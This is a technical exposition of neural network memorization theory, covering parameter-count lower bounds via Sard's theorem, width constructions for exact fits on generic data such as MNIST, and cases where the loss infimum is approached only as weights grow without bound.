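6. **Rank of Φ.** Draw random hidden weights, compute Φ and count its singular values above the numerical tolerance. If there are n of them, an exact fit exists for all labels. If the count stays below n as you add units, find the vectors c with cᵀΦ = 0 that persist for new random weights. An exact fit requires cᵀY = 0 for each of them, after subtracting any readout bias from Y.

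## Fewer hidden units than samples: counting trained parameters

If the hidden weights are frozen and training changes only the readout, a network with fewer hidden units than samples fails for almost all targets, just as a linear layer does when n exceeds d. With 60,000 samples, 154 frozen units and targets that have no preferred direction, the best readout leaves at least 99.7% of the squared error on average.

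Training the hidden weights too can lower the required width from n to roughly n/d, because it changes the column space of the hidden activations. Consider a network with one hidden unit, activation σ(z) = eᶻ and no biases, applied to the inputs 1 and 2. With hidden weight w and output weight v, its outputs are veʷ and ve²ʷ. If w is frozen at 0, both outputs equal v, so the network can fit only equal targets. For any fixed w, the possible output pairs lie on a line, and training w changes the slope of that line. The network can then fit any two nonzero targets of the same sign, using w = ln(y₂/y₁) and v = y₁²/y₂. For the targets 1 and 2, this gives w = ln 2 and v = ½.

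The relevant count is therefore the number of trained parameters. In a network with one output, each hidden unit has d input weights, a bias and a readout weight, so m units have m(d + 2) parameters.

### Too few parameters

Suppose we add a third sample, with input 3. The exponential unit's outputs now satisfy y₁y₃ = y₂² for every w and v, so the unit can fit the targets 1, 2 and 4, but not 1, 2 and 5. The outputs it can produce by varying its two parameters form a surface with zero volume in the three-dimensional space of possible targets.

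Madden and Thrampoulidis use Sard's theorem to prove this in general. Let θ be the vector of all P trained parameters and F(θ) the vector of the n training outputs. The Jacobian of F has n rows and P columns, so if P < n, its rank is below n at every θ. If F is also smooth, Sard's theorem implies that the set of possible outputs has measure zero, so almost all target vectors lie outside it. For one hidden layer with biases, this happens whenever m(d + 2) < n, whatever the inputs are.

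A short counting argument also proves that the possible outputs have measure zero when P < n. A unit cube of parameter space can be divided into k^P small cubes with side 1/k. Within the unit cube, F stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, so it maps each small cube into a region whose volume is at most a constant times 1/kⁿ. The total volume is then at most a constant times k^(P−n), which shrinks to zero as k grows. Countably many unit cubes cover the parameter space, so the set of all possible outputs also has measure zero.

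The limit on stretching is essential, because a continuous curve can fill a square. Madden and Thrampoulidis exclude such maps by assuming that σ has a continuous derivative. ReLU has a kink at zero, but it never stretches distances, so the counting argument still works. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, use a similar argument to show that a ReLU network of any depth needs at least n parameters to fit all targets in some interval on n samples.

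For almost all targets, a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of m units and q outputs cannot fit the n training samples exactly if m(d + q + 1) < nq. For other architectures, P is the number of trained parameters, with each counted once even if the network uses it in several places, as a convolutional network does.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee an exact fit. The exponential unit has two parameters, but it can't fit the targets 1 and −1 at the inputs 1 and 2. The monomial cap for polynomial activations also still applies, because the relation behind it holds for all hidden weights.

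### Doubling the width

For smooth activations, about twice the minimum number of parameters is enough. The proof by Madden and Thrampoulidis starts with the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the hidden weights alone. Row i of this matrix consists of m copies of the input xᵢ, with copy j multiplied by vⱼσ′(wⱼᵀxᵢ). Each unit therefore contributes a copy of X with rescaled rows, which has rank at most d. Different units rescale the rows differently, and together they can reach rank md.

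They do so for almost all inputs and weights if σ is analytic and not a polynomial. The rank is then the smaller of md and n. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved this in *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* using a special data set, and Madden and Thrampoulidis restate the idea simply. The samples form d equal groups, and each input in group k is nonzero only in its k-th entry. The Jacobian then splits into d blocks, each with n/d rows and m columns. Each block is, up to rescaling, a feature matrix for scalar inputs with activation σ′, so it has rank n/d if m ≥ n/d. The whole Jacobian then has rank n. As with the determinant of Φ, one example is enough to prove rank n for generic inputs.

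The rest of the construction has three steps:

1. Choose hidden weights W₀ and a readout v₀ at which this Jacobian has rank n. Let F(W) be the outputs with the readout fixed at v₀.
2. Because the rank is n, small changes to W can move the outputs in every direction. For any targets y, there is therefore some ε > 0 and some W near W₀ with F(W) = F(W₀) + ε(y − F(W₀)).
3. Solve this equation for y, which gives y = F(W)/ε − (1 − ε)F(W₀)/ε.

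The right-hand side is the output of a network with twice as many units. Half of them have hidden weights W and readout v₀/ε, and the other half have hidden weights W₀ and readout −(1 − ε)v₀/ε.

To illustrate the steps, consider exponential units with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and targets 3 and −1. On these inputs, one unit with readout weight 1 outputs e^(w₁) and e^(w₂). At W₀ = (0, 0), both outputs are 1 and the Jacobian is the identity matrix. With ε = ¼, step 2 requires outputs of 1.5 and 0.5, so the new weights are ln 1.5 and ln 0.5. The doubled network has readout weight 4 on the unit with the new weights and −3 on the unit with weights W₀, so its outputs are 4 · 1.5 − 3 · 1 = 3 and 4 · 0.5 − 3 · 1 = −1.

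The same two units can fit any targets on d samples in d dimensions if the inputs are the unit vectors along the axes. A frozen hidden layer would need d units. As ε approaches zero, W gets closer to W₀, but the readout weights grow without bound.

The original half of the network needs at least n/d units, so the doubled network needs

md ≥ 2n,

with m even. Madden and Thrampoulidis prove that this is sufficient for generic inputs and any targets. A network that satisfies it has at most about 2(1 + 2/d) times as many parameters as Sard's theorem requires, if m is no larger than necessary.

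Zhang and colleagues obtained the same width for hidden units without biases. They give the second half of the units the same hidden weights as the first half and the opposite readout weights, so the network initially outputs zero for every input. A small change to the hidden weights can then produce the outputs εy, and multiplying the readout weights by 1/ε gives y.

### Threshold and ReLU units

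The theorem of Madden and Thrampoulidis requires d ≥ n for activations that, like ReLU, are linear on each side of zero, so narrow ReLU networks need another construction. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) derived one in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* from a 1988 result by Eric Baum on threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise.

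Baum considered targets of 0 and 1 and inputs in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. For any d samples with target 1, two threshold units can mark a thin slab around the hyperplane through their inputs that contains no other samples. The difference between the two units' outputs is 1 inside the slab and 0 outside. Repeating this for all samples with target 1 takes about n/d units if these samples are at most half the data. If they are the majority, the network can mark the samples with target 0 instead.

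Bubeck and colleagues replaced the constant 1 inside the slab with a linear function vᵀx. For d samples with linearly independent inputs, some v fits any d real targets, as for a single linear layer. Four ReLU units can produce a function that equals vᵀx on the samples inside the slab and 0 on all the others. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and v = (3, −1) fits the targets 3 and −1. The function

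10[relu(1.3x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 0.5) − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − relu(1.3x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 1.5) + relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)]

equals 3 and −1 at these inputs and 0 at the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3). Four more units could fit the other two samples without changing the outputs at the first two. In general, 4⌈n/d⌉ ReLU units are enough.

With q outputs, each output needs its own v, but two of the four units don't depend on v, so the outputs can share them. A slab then takes 2q + 2 units, which is 22 for ten outputs. If the 50,000 CIFAR10 images were generic, 22 slabs would cover them all, since 22 × 2,352 is more than 50,000. Those slabs take 22 units each, so 484 trained units could fit any targets exactly. This helps to explain how the network with 512 hidden ReLU units almost fitted random labels on these images. A readout on 512 frozen units could not have come close.

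### A worked case with 60,000 images

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 pixels, so n = 60,000 and d = 784. The table gives the widths that suffice for generic inputs of this size and one output.

| Construction | Activation | Targets | Sufficient width | Units needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen hidden weights | smooth, not a polynomial | any | n | 60,000 |
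| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | any | 4⌈n/d⌉ | 308 |
| Madden and Thrampoulidis, Zhang and colleagues | smooth, not a polynomial | any | 2n/d, rounded up to an even number | 154 |
| Baum | threshold | 0 and 1 | n/d + 3 | 80 |

The lower limit comes from Sard's theorem. A network with 76 units has 76 × 786 = 59,736 parameters, fewer than the 60,000 targets, so it can't fit generic targets. With 77 units, it has 60,522 parameters, so the theorem no longer rules out a fit. For smooth activations, these results don't settle whether networks with 77 to 153 units can fit generic targets.

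The network with 154 units has 121,044 parameters. The frozen network trains only 60,000 readout weights, but it also has to store 47.1 million hidden weights and biases.

With one output for each of the ten digits, there are 600,000 target values. By Sard's theorem, a network with 754 smooth units cannot fit generic targets exactly. A network with 1,540 smooth units can, because each output can have its own block of 154. If the number of outputs q is larger than half the input dimension d, using separate blocks takes more units than the number of samples n, so Madden and Thrampoulidis instead use a frozen hidden layer with n units.

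MNIST is not generic. Pixels near the edge are black in every image, so the weights on these pixels have no effect. If 84 of the 784 pixels were always black, d would effectively be 700, and the sufficient width would rise from 154 to 172. Pixel values are also whole numbers from 0 to 255, so there are only finitely many possible data sets of this size. A finite set has measure zero, so a theorem about generic inputs can't guarantee anything about a particular collection of images.

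Madden and Thrampoulidis therefore suggest testing the actual data by drawing random hidden weights for half the units and computing the rank of the Jacobian with respect to these weights. For 77 units and MNIST, the matrix has 60,000 rows and 60,368 columns. If its rank is 60,000, a network with 154 units can fit any targets on these images. The weights have to be small enough for the Taylor series of the activation to converge at every weighted sum. A lower rank does not rule out an exact fit, because the test leaves out the readout weights and the actual targets may be easier to fit than generic ones.

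The digit labels take only ten values, so they are not generic either, and Sard's theorem does not prove that 76 units are too few to fit them.

### The dimension of the set of exact fits

When there are more parameters than target values, exact fits are usually not isolated. In a linear layer with rank n and one output, they form a flat set of dimension d − n. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved the corresponding result for networks with smooth activations. After an arbitrarily small change to the targets, if one is needed at all, the set of exact fits is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension

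P − nq.

Each target value imposes one equation on the parameters and normally removes one dimension. This can fail only if the Jacobian has rank below nq at some exact fit. By Sard's theorem, the targets with such a fit form a set of measure zero.

For example, the exponential unit has two parameters, so on the inputs 1 and 2 the expected dimension is 0. The targets 1 and 2 have a single exact fit, as expected. But if both targets are 0, v = 0 fits them for every w, so the exact fits form a line. Changing both targets to 0.001 leaves only one exact fit, w = 0 and v = 0.001.

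Cooper's theorem does not guarantee that exact fits exist, so it has to be combined with an existence result, such as the one for md ≥ 2n. For the network with 154 smooth units and generic data of MNIST's size, the exact fits form a surface of dimension 121,044 − 60,000 = 61,044. Cooper also shows that at a typical exact fit the loss curves upwards in nq directions and has zero curvature in the remaining P − nq.

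### Deeper networks

Two neighbouring hidden layers with a and b units have ab weights between them. The number of parameters can therefore grow with the square of the number of units, and about √n units might be enough for n samples. Madden (2024), in *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations*, showed that networks with at least two hidden layers can achieve this. If there are L hidden layers and the activations are analytic near some point and not polynomials there, fewer than

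2√(2nq) + q + L

hidden units are enough for generic data.

The proof treats the second-to-last hidden layer as the input to a network with one hidden layer. If the last two hidden layers have a and b units, in that order, the condition for one output is b ≥ 2⌈n/(a − 1)⌉, which is the earlier bound 2n/d with a − 1 in place of d, rounded up. In networks with more than two hidden layers, the earlier layers only have to pass on one number per sample.

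Madden also used Sard's theorem to obtain a lower limit. With one output and two hidden layers, a network with fewer than

√(2n + (d + 1)² − 5) − d + 1

units, including the output unit, cannot fit generic data. This is close to √(2n) only if n is large compared with d². If d² is much larger than n, the expression is close to n/d, because each unit in the first hidden layer already has d weights.

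The table shows the difference for 60,000 samples and one output.

| Input dimension d | One hidden layer: sufficient | Two hidden layers: lower limit | Two hidden layers: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 154 | 75 | 695 |
| 10 | 12,000 | 338 | 695 |

For inputs with ten entries, a second hidden layer greatly reduces the number of units needed. By Sard's theorem, a single hidden layer would need at least 5,000 units. For inputs the size of MNIST images (d = 784), Madden's construction uses more units than a single hidden layer needs, unless the number of samples n exceeds about 2d², or 1.2 million.

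Madden's bound is less precise about parameters because the proof uses only the weights between the last two hidden layers. A deep network with many weights elsewhere may have a much higher capacity than the bound gives. Madden leaves open whether it does.

### Clustered inputs

Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2023), in *On Non-Approximability of Zero Loss Global L^2 Minimizers by Gradient Descent*, state that deep ReLU networks with P < nq cannot fit generic training data exactly. They consider classification, where all samples in a class have the same target vector. Their proof examines the points where the gradient of the loss is zero. At such a point, the vector of errors is perpendicular to every column of the Jacobian. The Jacobian has only P columns, so at least nq − P dimensions remain in which the errors can be nonzero.

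For generic targets, the conclusion follows from Sard's theorem. For fixed class labels, it depends on what "generic" means. An error vector of zero is also perpendicular to every column, so the argument does not exclude an exact fit. In fact, some exact fits survive any small change to the inputs. Suppose that every input in class A is a number between 0 and 1 and every input in class B is a number between 2 and 3. The function

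relu(x − 1) − relu(x − 2)

is 0 on class A and 1 on class B, for any number of samples. These data sets do not have measure zero, because moving every input slightly leaves almost all of them within the two intervals.

Chen and Muñoz Ewald describe generic inputs as "highly random and unstructured" and treat clustered inputs as the exception. In earlier work, they constructed ReLU networks that fit sufficiently clustered data exactly. In these networks, the input dimension, the width and the number of hidden layers all equal the number of classes. For ten classes, such a network has 11 layers of weights with 110 parameters each, or 1,210 in total, however many samples there are.

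### Separated inputs and finitely many labels

With C classes, there are Cⁿ ways to label n samples. These labelings form a finite set, which has measure zero, so a network with fewer than n parameters can fit all of them without contradicting Sard's theorem. Even a curve, which needs only one parameter, can pass through any finite set of points.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, constructed deep ReLU networks that fit n samples with only about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The inputs must not lie too close together. Yang and Yang extended the construction to networks with adjustable width and depth. It has three stages:

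1. The first layer projects each input onto a line and rescales the results so that any two of them are at least 2 apart. Their integer parts are then all different.
2. The next layers divide the projected inputs into blocks of neighbours. For each block, the network stores one long number that contains the integer parts of all its inputs in binary, and another that contains their labels.
3. The last layers read the digits of both numbers, find the integer that matches the current input, and output the corresponding label.

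For example, suppose a block has projected inputs 1, 3, 6 and 8, with labels 1, 0, 1 and 1. In four-digit binary, the inputs are 0001, 0011, 0110 and 1000. Joined together, these digits form the number 4,968, and the labels 1011 form the number 11. For the input 6, the network finds a match in the third group of digits and outputs the third label, 1.

A network with fewer parameters must store them more precisely. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) defines *bit complexity* as the largest number of bits that any parameter in the network needs. Multiplying it by the number of parameters gives an estimate of the total storage. To fit every set of two-class labels on a million samples, a network needs at least a million bits, so one with 1,000 parameters needs about 1,000 bits per parameter on average, far more than the 32 bits of an ordinary weight. Vardi and colleagues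 prove that such high precision is unavoidable when there are far fewer parameters than samples.

The construction depends on both assumptions. If the targets can be any real numbers in an interval, they can't all be stored in a fixed number of binary digits, and Yang and Yang show that the network needs at least n parameters however far apart the inputs are. If the smallest distance between inputs can shrink exponentially with n, the number of parameters must also grow in proportion to n, even with only two labels.

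The network size needed for an exact fit can also depend on how the classes are arranged rather than on the number of samples. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026) proved such a bound for convolutional networks with threshold units in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*. These networks give an image and all its shifted copies the same output, so they cannot fit the data exactly if two shifted copies have different labels, just as no network can fit identical inputs with different labels.

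Their algorithm begins with a layer of random filters. It then picks a random image from the first class and adds a second-layer filter that responds to this image and others near it, including shifted copies, but to no image from the second class. It repeats this step with images from the first class that no second-layer filter responds to yet. The number of second-layer filters is at most the number of clusters needed to cover the first class, and clusters close to the second class must be smaller. Adding samples within the same clusters does not require more filters.

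On real images, the reduction in layer size was limited. Dirksen and colleagues measured how the second layer grew as it had to fit a larger fraction of the samples. On MNIST, it grew slowly up to about 90% of the samples, after which each further sample required its own filter. On CIFAR10, this began at about 40%. Building in the invariance helped when the data contained shifted copies. With four shifted versions of every image, a fully connected network built by the same method needed 3.98 times as many second-layer units on MNIST and 3.92 times as many on CIFAR10.

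### Bits per parameter in trained language models

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information training stores in each parameter. They trained small language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and calculated how many bits each trained model shortened the encoding of its training data by. As the data grew, this total levelled off at the model's capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The trained models therefore used far less of their precision than the √n constructions require, and their capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Other measurements give somewhat lower values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic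 facts, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 for an adapter trained on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. All these figures measure what training stored within a limited number of steps, so they are lower bounds on what the best possible weights could store.

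## When the loss approaches zero but no weights reach it

A network can sometimes bring its training loss as close to zero as desired even though no weights fit the data exactly. For example, a logistic unit with a single weight w, input 1 and target 1 has loss ½(1 − σ(w))². This loss is about 0.007 at w = 2, 0.00002 at w = 5 and 0.000000001 at w = 10, but it stays above zero at every finite w.

The infimum of a loss is the largest number that the loss never falls below. It is attained if some finite weights give exactly that loss. For this unit, the infimum is zero and is not attained. An unattained infimum can also be positive. When the target is 2, for example, this unit's loss approaches ½ but never reaches it.

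### Targets of 0 and 1, and the logistic loss

If every target of a logistic unit is 0 or 1, the squared loss has infimum zero exactly when the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w makes wᵀx positive on every sample with target 1 and negative on every sample with target 0. Scaling up this w pushes each output towards its target, but no finite weights give zero loss, because a logistic output never equals 0 or 1. Targets of 0.01 and 0.99 have finite preimages under the logistic function, but separability alone doesn't guarantee that any weights fit them exactly.

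The logistic loss is the cross-entropy loss for labels yᵢ of 1 and −1,

Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢwᵀxᵢ)).

Each term is positive for every finite w. On separable data, scaling up a separating w sends all the terms to zero, so the infimum is again zero and no finite w attains it. By Cover's count, randomly labeled data with fewer than about 2d samples is typically separable.

The weights grow slowly in this case. With one sample, input 1 and label 1, gradient descent with very small steps from w = 0 satisfies w + eʷ = t + 1 at time t. The weight reaches 10 at about t = 22,000 and 20 at about t = 485 million.

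Classifiers with several classes usually apply softmax, which turns the outputs into positive probabilities that sum to 1, and then the cross-entropy loss. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2023), in *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?*, point out that this loss has no minimum for a single training example, whatever the architecture. The same argument applies to any network that classifies all its training samples correctly, because multiplying its readout by a growing factor sends the loss to zero. Adding hidden units doesn't give the loss a minimum, since it makes correct classification easier.

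### Output sets that are not closed

With the squared loss and a linear readout, the cause is instead that the set of output vectors the network can produce for fixed inputs is not closed. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. For example, the interval of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is not closed, because 0 and 1 are missing.

Le and colleagues prove that an architecture attains the infimum of its squared loss on every finite data set if and only if, for every finite set of inputs, the set of outputs it can produce is closed. If the set is closed, we can pick any output in it and discard all those farther from the targets. The remaining outputs form a closed and bounded set, on which a continuous loss always has a minimum. If the set is not closed, some sequence of its outputs converges to a vector outside it. When that vector is the target,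 the infimum of the loss is zero, but no weights attain it.

Lim and colleagues show that if no weights attain the infimum of the loss, any sequence of weights whose loss approaches it must be unbounded. If the sequence were bounded, some subsequence would converge to finite weights. Because the loss is continuous, those weights would attain the infimum, contradicting the assumption.

### Two nearly equal units with opposite readouts

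The exponential units from the previous section provide a small example. Take two of them without biases, with hidden weights 1/k and −1/k and readout weights k/2 and −k/2. Their combined output is

(k/2)(e^(x/k) − e^(−x/k)),

which approaches x as k grows. For the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 with targets equal to the inputs, the loss is 0.0011 at k = 10 and about 0.0000001 at k = 100.

No finite weights fit these four samples exactly, although the network has four parameters. Each unit produces vrˣ for some r > 0, so the outputs of two units satisfy

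f(x + 2) = (r₁ + r₂)f(x + 1) − r₁r₂f(x).

The targets 0, 1, 2 and 3 require r₁ + r₂ = 2 and r₁r₂ = 1, so r₁ = r₂ = 1. But then both units are constant and can't fit the targets.

Changing only the last target shows what happens nearby:

| Target at x = 3 | Infimum of the loss | Attained? | Readout weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.01 | 0 | yes | ±5 |
| 3.0001 | 0 | yes | ±50 |
| 3 | 0 | no | grow without limit |
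| 2.99 | above 0, at most 0.00005 | no | grow without limit |

For 3.01, the exact fit is 5(1.1ˣ − 0.9ˣ). For 2.99, r₁r₂ would have to be 1.01, which is impossible for two real numbers that add up to 2. The best approximations again arise only in the limit where the two units merge.

Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, describe this mechanism for general smooth activations. Let two units have hidden weights w + εu and w − εu, where u has length 1, and readout weights c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε). As ε shrinks to zero, their joint output tends to

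cσ(wᵀx) + a(uᵀx)σ′(wᵀx).

The last term is a derivative of the unit's output with respect to its hidden weights. Two ordinary units can approximate it as closely as desired, but in general they can't equal it.

### The six-point ReLU example

ReLU networks with more than one output can fail in a similar way on finite data. Lim and colleagues constructed six samples for a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs. For a positive number k, let the hidden units compute

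h₁ = relu(−x₁ + (2k + 1)x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₁ + (k − 1)x₂),

and let the outputs be h₁ − 2h₂ and h₂/k.

| Input | Target | Network output |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 1/k) |
| (2, 0) | (−4, 0) | (−4, 2/k) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The squared error is 5/k², so the infimum is zero. At k = 100 the error is 0.0005, and the largest hidden weight is already 201.

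No exact fit exists. In an exact fit, the 2 by 2 readout matrix would have to be invertible, because the targets (2, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) do not lie on a line. The targets would therefore determine the hidden outputs. On the first five samples, the second coordinate of the target is always 0, and the first is 2, 1, 0, −2 and −4. Each hidden unit's output on these samples would then have to be a constant plus some multiple of (2, 1, 0, −2, −4).

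The differences between neighbouring entries of that vector are −1, −1, −2 and −2. A ReLU unit on equally spaced inputs can't produce any nonzero multiple of this pattern, because the differences between its outputs are all equal while it is active and zero while it is inactive, with at most one intermediate value where it switches. Both units would therefore have to be constant on the five samples, so the network could not fit them.

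The growing weights again belong to two nearly equal units. Because relu(cz) = c · relu(z) for positive c, we can scale each hidden weight vector to length 1 and multiply its readout weights by the original length without changing the network's output. As k grows, both hidden weight vectors point almost exactly along the second axis, and the two units' rescaled weights in the first output are close to 2k and −2k.

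The network has 12 parameters and 12 target values, so comparing these counts does not reveal the problem. Adding a third hidden unit makes an exact fit possible. With the units relu(−x₁), relu(x₁) and relu(x₂), the outputs relu(−x₁) − 2relu(x₁) + 2relu(x₂) and relu(x₂) fit all six samples.

### Failures with positive probability

Lim and colleagues found that, for hyperbolic tangent units, there is a set of targets with positive measure for which no weights reach the lowest loss the network can approach. The six-point example depends on particular targets, so it might have been a rare coincidence. They used a single hidden unit with a readout weight and bias, the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and the targets 0, 2 and 1. This network's output either rises everywhere, falls everywhere or is constant. The closest nondecreasing outputs to the targets are (0, 1.5, 1.5). A steep unit that switches between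 the inputs 0 and 1 can come arbitrarily close to these values, but its last two outputs are never equal. The loss therefore approaches 0.25 without reaching it. The same argument holds after small changes to the targets, so the failure occurs across a whole region of target vectors.

Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner (2022), in *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods*, settle the three-point case for a logistic unit, which produces the same functions as a hyperbolic tangent unit once the readout has a bias. If the middle target lies strictly between the other two, an exact fit exists. If it is the highest or lowest, including ties, and the three targets are not all equal, the infimum is unattained. Its value is

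¼(y₂ − y*)²,

where y* is whichever of the outer targets is closer to the middle target y₂. The infimum is zero if the middle target ties with a neighbour, as in (0, 1, 1), and positive otherwise.

If the three targets are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the middle one is the highest or lowest with probability 2/3. With one hidden unit, the loss therefore has no minimum more often than the network fits the targets exactly. Adding a second hidden unit removes this problem, because two units and a readout bias can fit any three targets.

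### When finite data guarantee a minimum

Le and colleagues prove that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, some choice of weights reaches the infimum of the squared loss on any given finite data set. This holds for any width, and even if a fixed set of weights must be zero.

With one output, the set of outputs the network can produce on the training samples is closed. Each unit has a single readout weight v, and v · relu(z) equals relu(|v|z) or −relu(|v|z), so we can absorb the size of v into the hidden weights. Once we fix the sign of each readout weight and the samples on which each unit is active, the outputs are linear functions of the rescaled weights, which only have to satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. The possible outputs therefore form a cone with finitely many flat faces, which is closed. There are finitely many choices of signs and active samples,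 so the full output set is a finite union of these cones and is also closed. This argument doesn't extend to two outputs, because each unit then has two readout weights and the rescaling can absorb only one.

Lim and colleagues left open whether ReLU networks can fail on a set of targets with positive measure. A result by Le and colleagues rules this out for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

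For any activation, this problem doesn't occur if the network can fit every choice of targets on the given inputs, for example with n hidden units under the conditions of the interpolation theorem. The set of possible outputs is then the whole space, which is closed. This assumes the squared loss and a linear readout, so it doesn't cover logistic outputs with targets of 0 and 1.

### When the inputs follow a continuous distribution

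Many papers study the average squared error over a continuous distribution of inputs instead of a finite sample. ReLU networks can then fail in a way that finite data would prevent. The two units in

k · relu(x) − k · relu(x − 1/k)

form a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/k. On finite data, a steep enough ramp fits between two neighbouring inputs and matches a step from 0 to 1 exactly. If the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, the integrated squared error is 1/(3k), which is never zero. Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses*, note that for such step-shaped targets the infimum is zero and unattained.

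Under some conditions, a continuous target function guarantees that some weights reach the minimum loss. Jentzen and Riekert prove this for a ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer and one output when the target has a bounded slope. Their theorem allows any input distribution on a bounded interval, including a finite data set. *On the Existence of Optimal Shallow Feedforward Networks with ReLU Activation* (Dereich and Kassing, 2023) extends the result to several inputs and all continuous targets under conditions such as the inputs having a continuous density that is positive on a bounded convex region.

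The proof adds the discontinuous limits to the set of candidate functions, so that a best candidate exists, and then shows that a genuine network has a lower error than any discontinuous candidate. Replacing a step from 0 to 1 with a narrow ramp centred on it shows why. Near the jump, a continuous target is almost equal to some constant c. Over the width of the ramp, the mean squared error is ½ − c + c² for the step and ⅓ − c + c² for the ramp, so the ramp's error is lower by 1/6 for every c.

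This advantage can vanish with a second hidden layer. Kassing (2026), in *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property*, constructed a continuous target on a square for which a network with two ReLU units in its first hidden layer and one in its second has no minimum. The key functions are

relu(1 + relu(x₂) − t · relu(x₁)).

As t grows, they approach a function that jumps from 1 + relu(x₂) to 0 at x₁ = 0. For finite t, the ramp lies entirely to the right of the jump, and its width, (1 + relu(x₂))/t, has a bend at x₂ = 0. Shifting the ramp can't centre it for every x₂, because the shift has to be a linear function of x₂. Kassing chose the target so that the squared error exceeds that of the jump by

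25/(8t) + 19M/(12t²),

where M is a positive constant in the target's definition. A steeper ramp is therefore always better. The infimum is positive, since the target is not piecewise linear and no sequence of these networks can approach it. The counterexample answers an open question about deep ReLU networks, but it concerns a continuous distribution and does not show that they fail on finite data.

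Smooth activations fail for much simpler targets. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, study polynomial targets of degree 2 or more and activations such as the logistic sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ). If the network is large enough, the infimum is zero and unattained. For the target x², two hidden units are enough. With softplus units, the function

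(4/h²)[σ(hx) + σ(−hx) − 2 ln 2]

approaches x² as h shrinks. At h = 0.1 its error is at most about 0.0004 for x between −1 and 1, but the readout weights are 400.

The network can't equal x² everywhere because its output grows at most linearly for large x. Kranz and colleagues prove that a network with one input can match such a polynomial at only a limited number of points, and that this limit depends on the architecture. Their result therefore covers continuous distributions and finite data sets with more samples than the network can fit, so it does not contradict the interpolation theorem.

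For polynomial activations, the required width can be exact. Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, consider one input spread evenly over an interval, the activation σ(z) = zᴷ, and a target whose graph is a sloping straight line. The infimum is always zero, and the network attains it if and only if it has at least K hidden units. For a cubic activation, that means three:

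x = [(x + 1)³ + (x − 1)³ − 2x³]/6.

Two cubic units can approach the line but never equal it. For example, [(1 + hx)³ − (1 − hx)³]/(6h) equals x + h²x³/3, which approaches x as h goes to 0. In an exact fit, the x³ and x² terms of the two units would have to cancel. This forces both units to be multiples of the same cubic, so their x terms cancel too. The July 2026 theorem is about a continuous distribution, but the conclusion for cubic units also holds for finite data with at least four distinct inputs, because a polynomial of degree 3 or less that agrees with a line at four points is that line.

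### Signs during training

When no weights attain the infimum of the loss, the loss typically keeps falling while the norm of the weights keeps growing. Kranz and colleagues prove that, for smooth activations, gradient descent with infinitely small steps either converges to a point where the gradient is zero or sends the weights to infinity. In their polynomial setting, the weights must diverge if the loss ever falls below some positive threshold.

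They also trained networks with three hidden layers on polynomial targets, using SGD and Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes. The weight norms grew as the loss fell. The norms also grew on MNIST, but that run used the cross-entropy loss, which makes the weights of any correct classifier grow. It therefore provides little evidence about the kind of failure seen with polynomials.

Ordinary training often stops long before the weights become huge. Martinelli and colleagues trained small softplus networks from random starting weights and found pairs of merging units on every data set they tried, more often when the target function was rough. The slope of the loss along such a path shrinks like ε³, where 2ε is the distance between the two hidden weight vectors, while the curvature in other directions grows like 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable once the curvature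 exceeds 2/η, so it gets stuck when ε is roughly proportional to √η, at a point that looks like a flat minimum with finite weights. A step size 100 times smaller allows the readout weights to grow only about ten times larger.

To find these cases, Martinelli and colleagues looked for units with nearly equal hidden weights and large readout weights, and checked that late updates changed almost nothing else. They then repeatedly divided ε by a constant, rescaled the readout weights to match, and resumed training. The loss fell each time, which is evidence that the minimum lies at infinity. However, this minimum may be only local, and the network may have a better exact fit elsewhere.

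Large weights alone are not proof that no exact fit exists. In the table above, readout weights of ±50 fit the target 3.0001 exactly. Weights can also be large but finite when the number of samples is close to the width.

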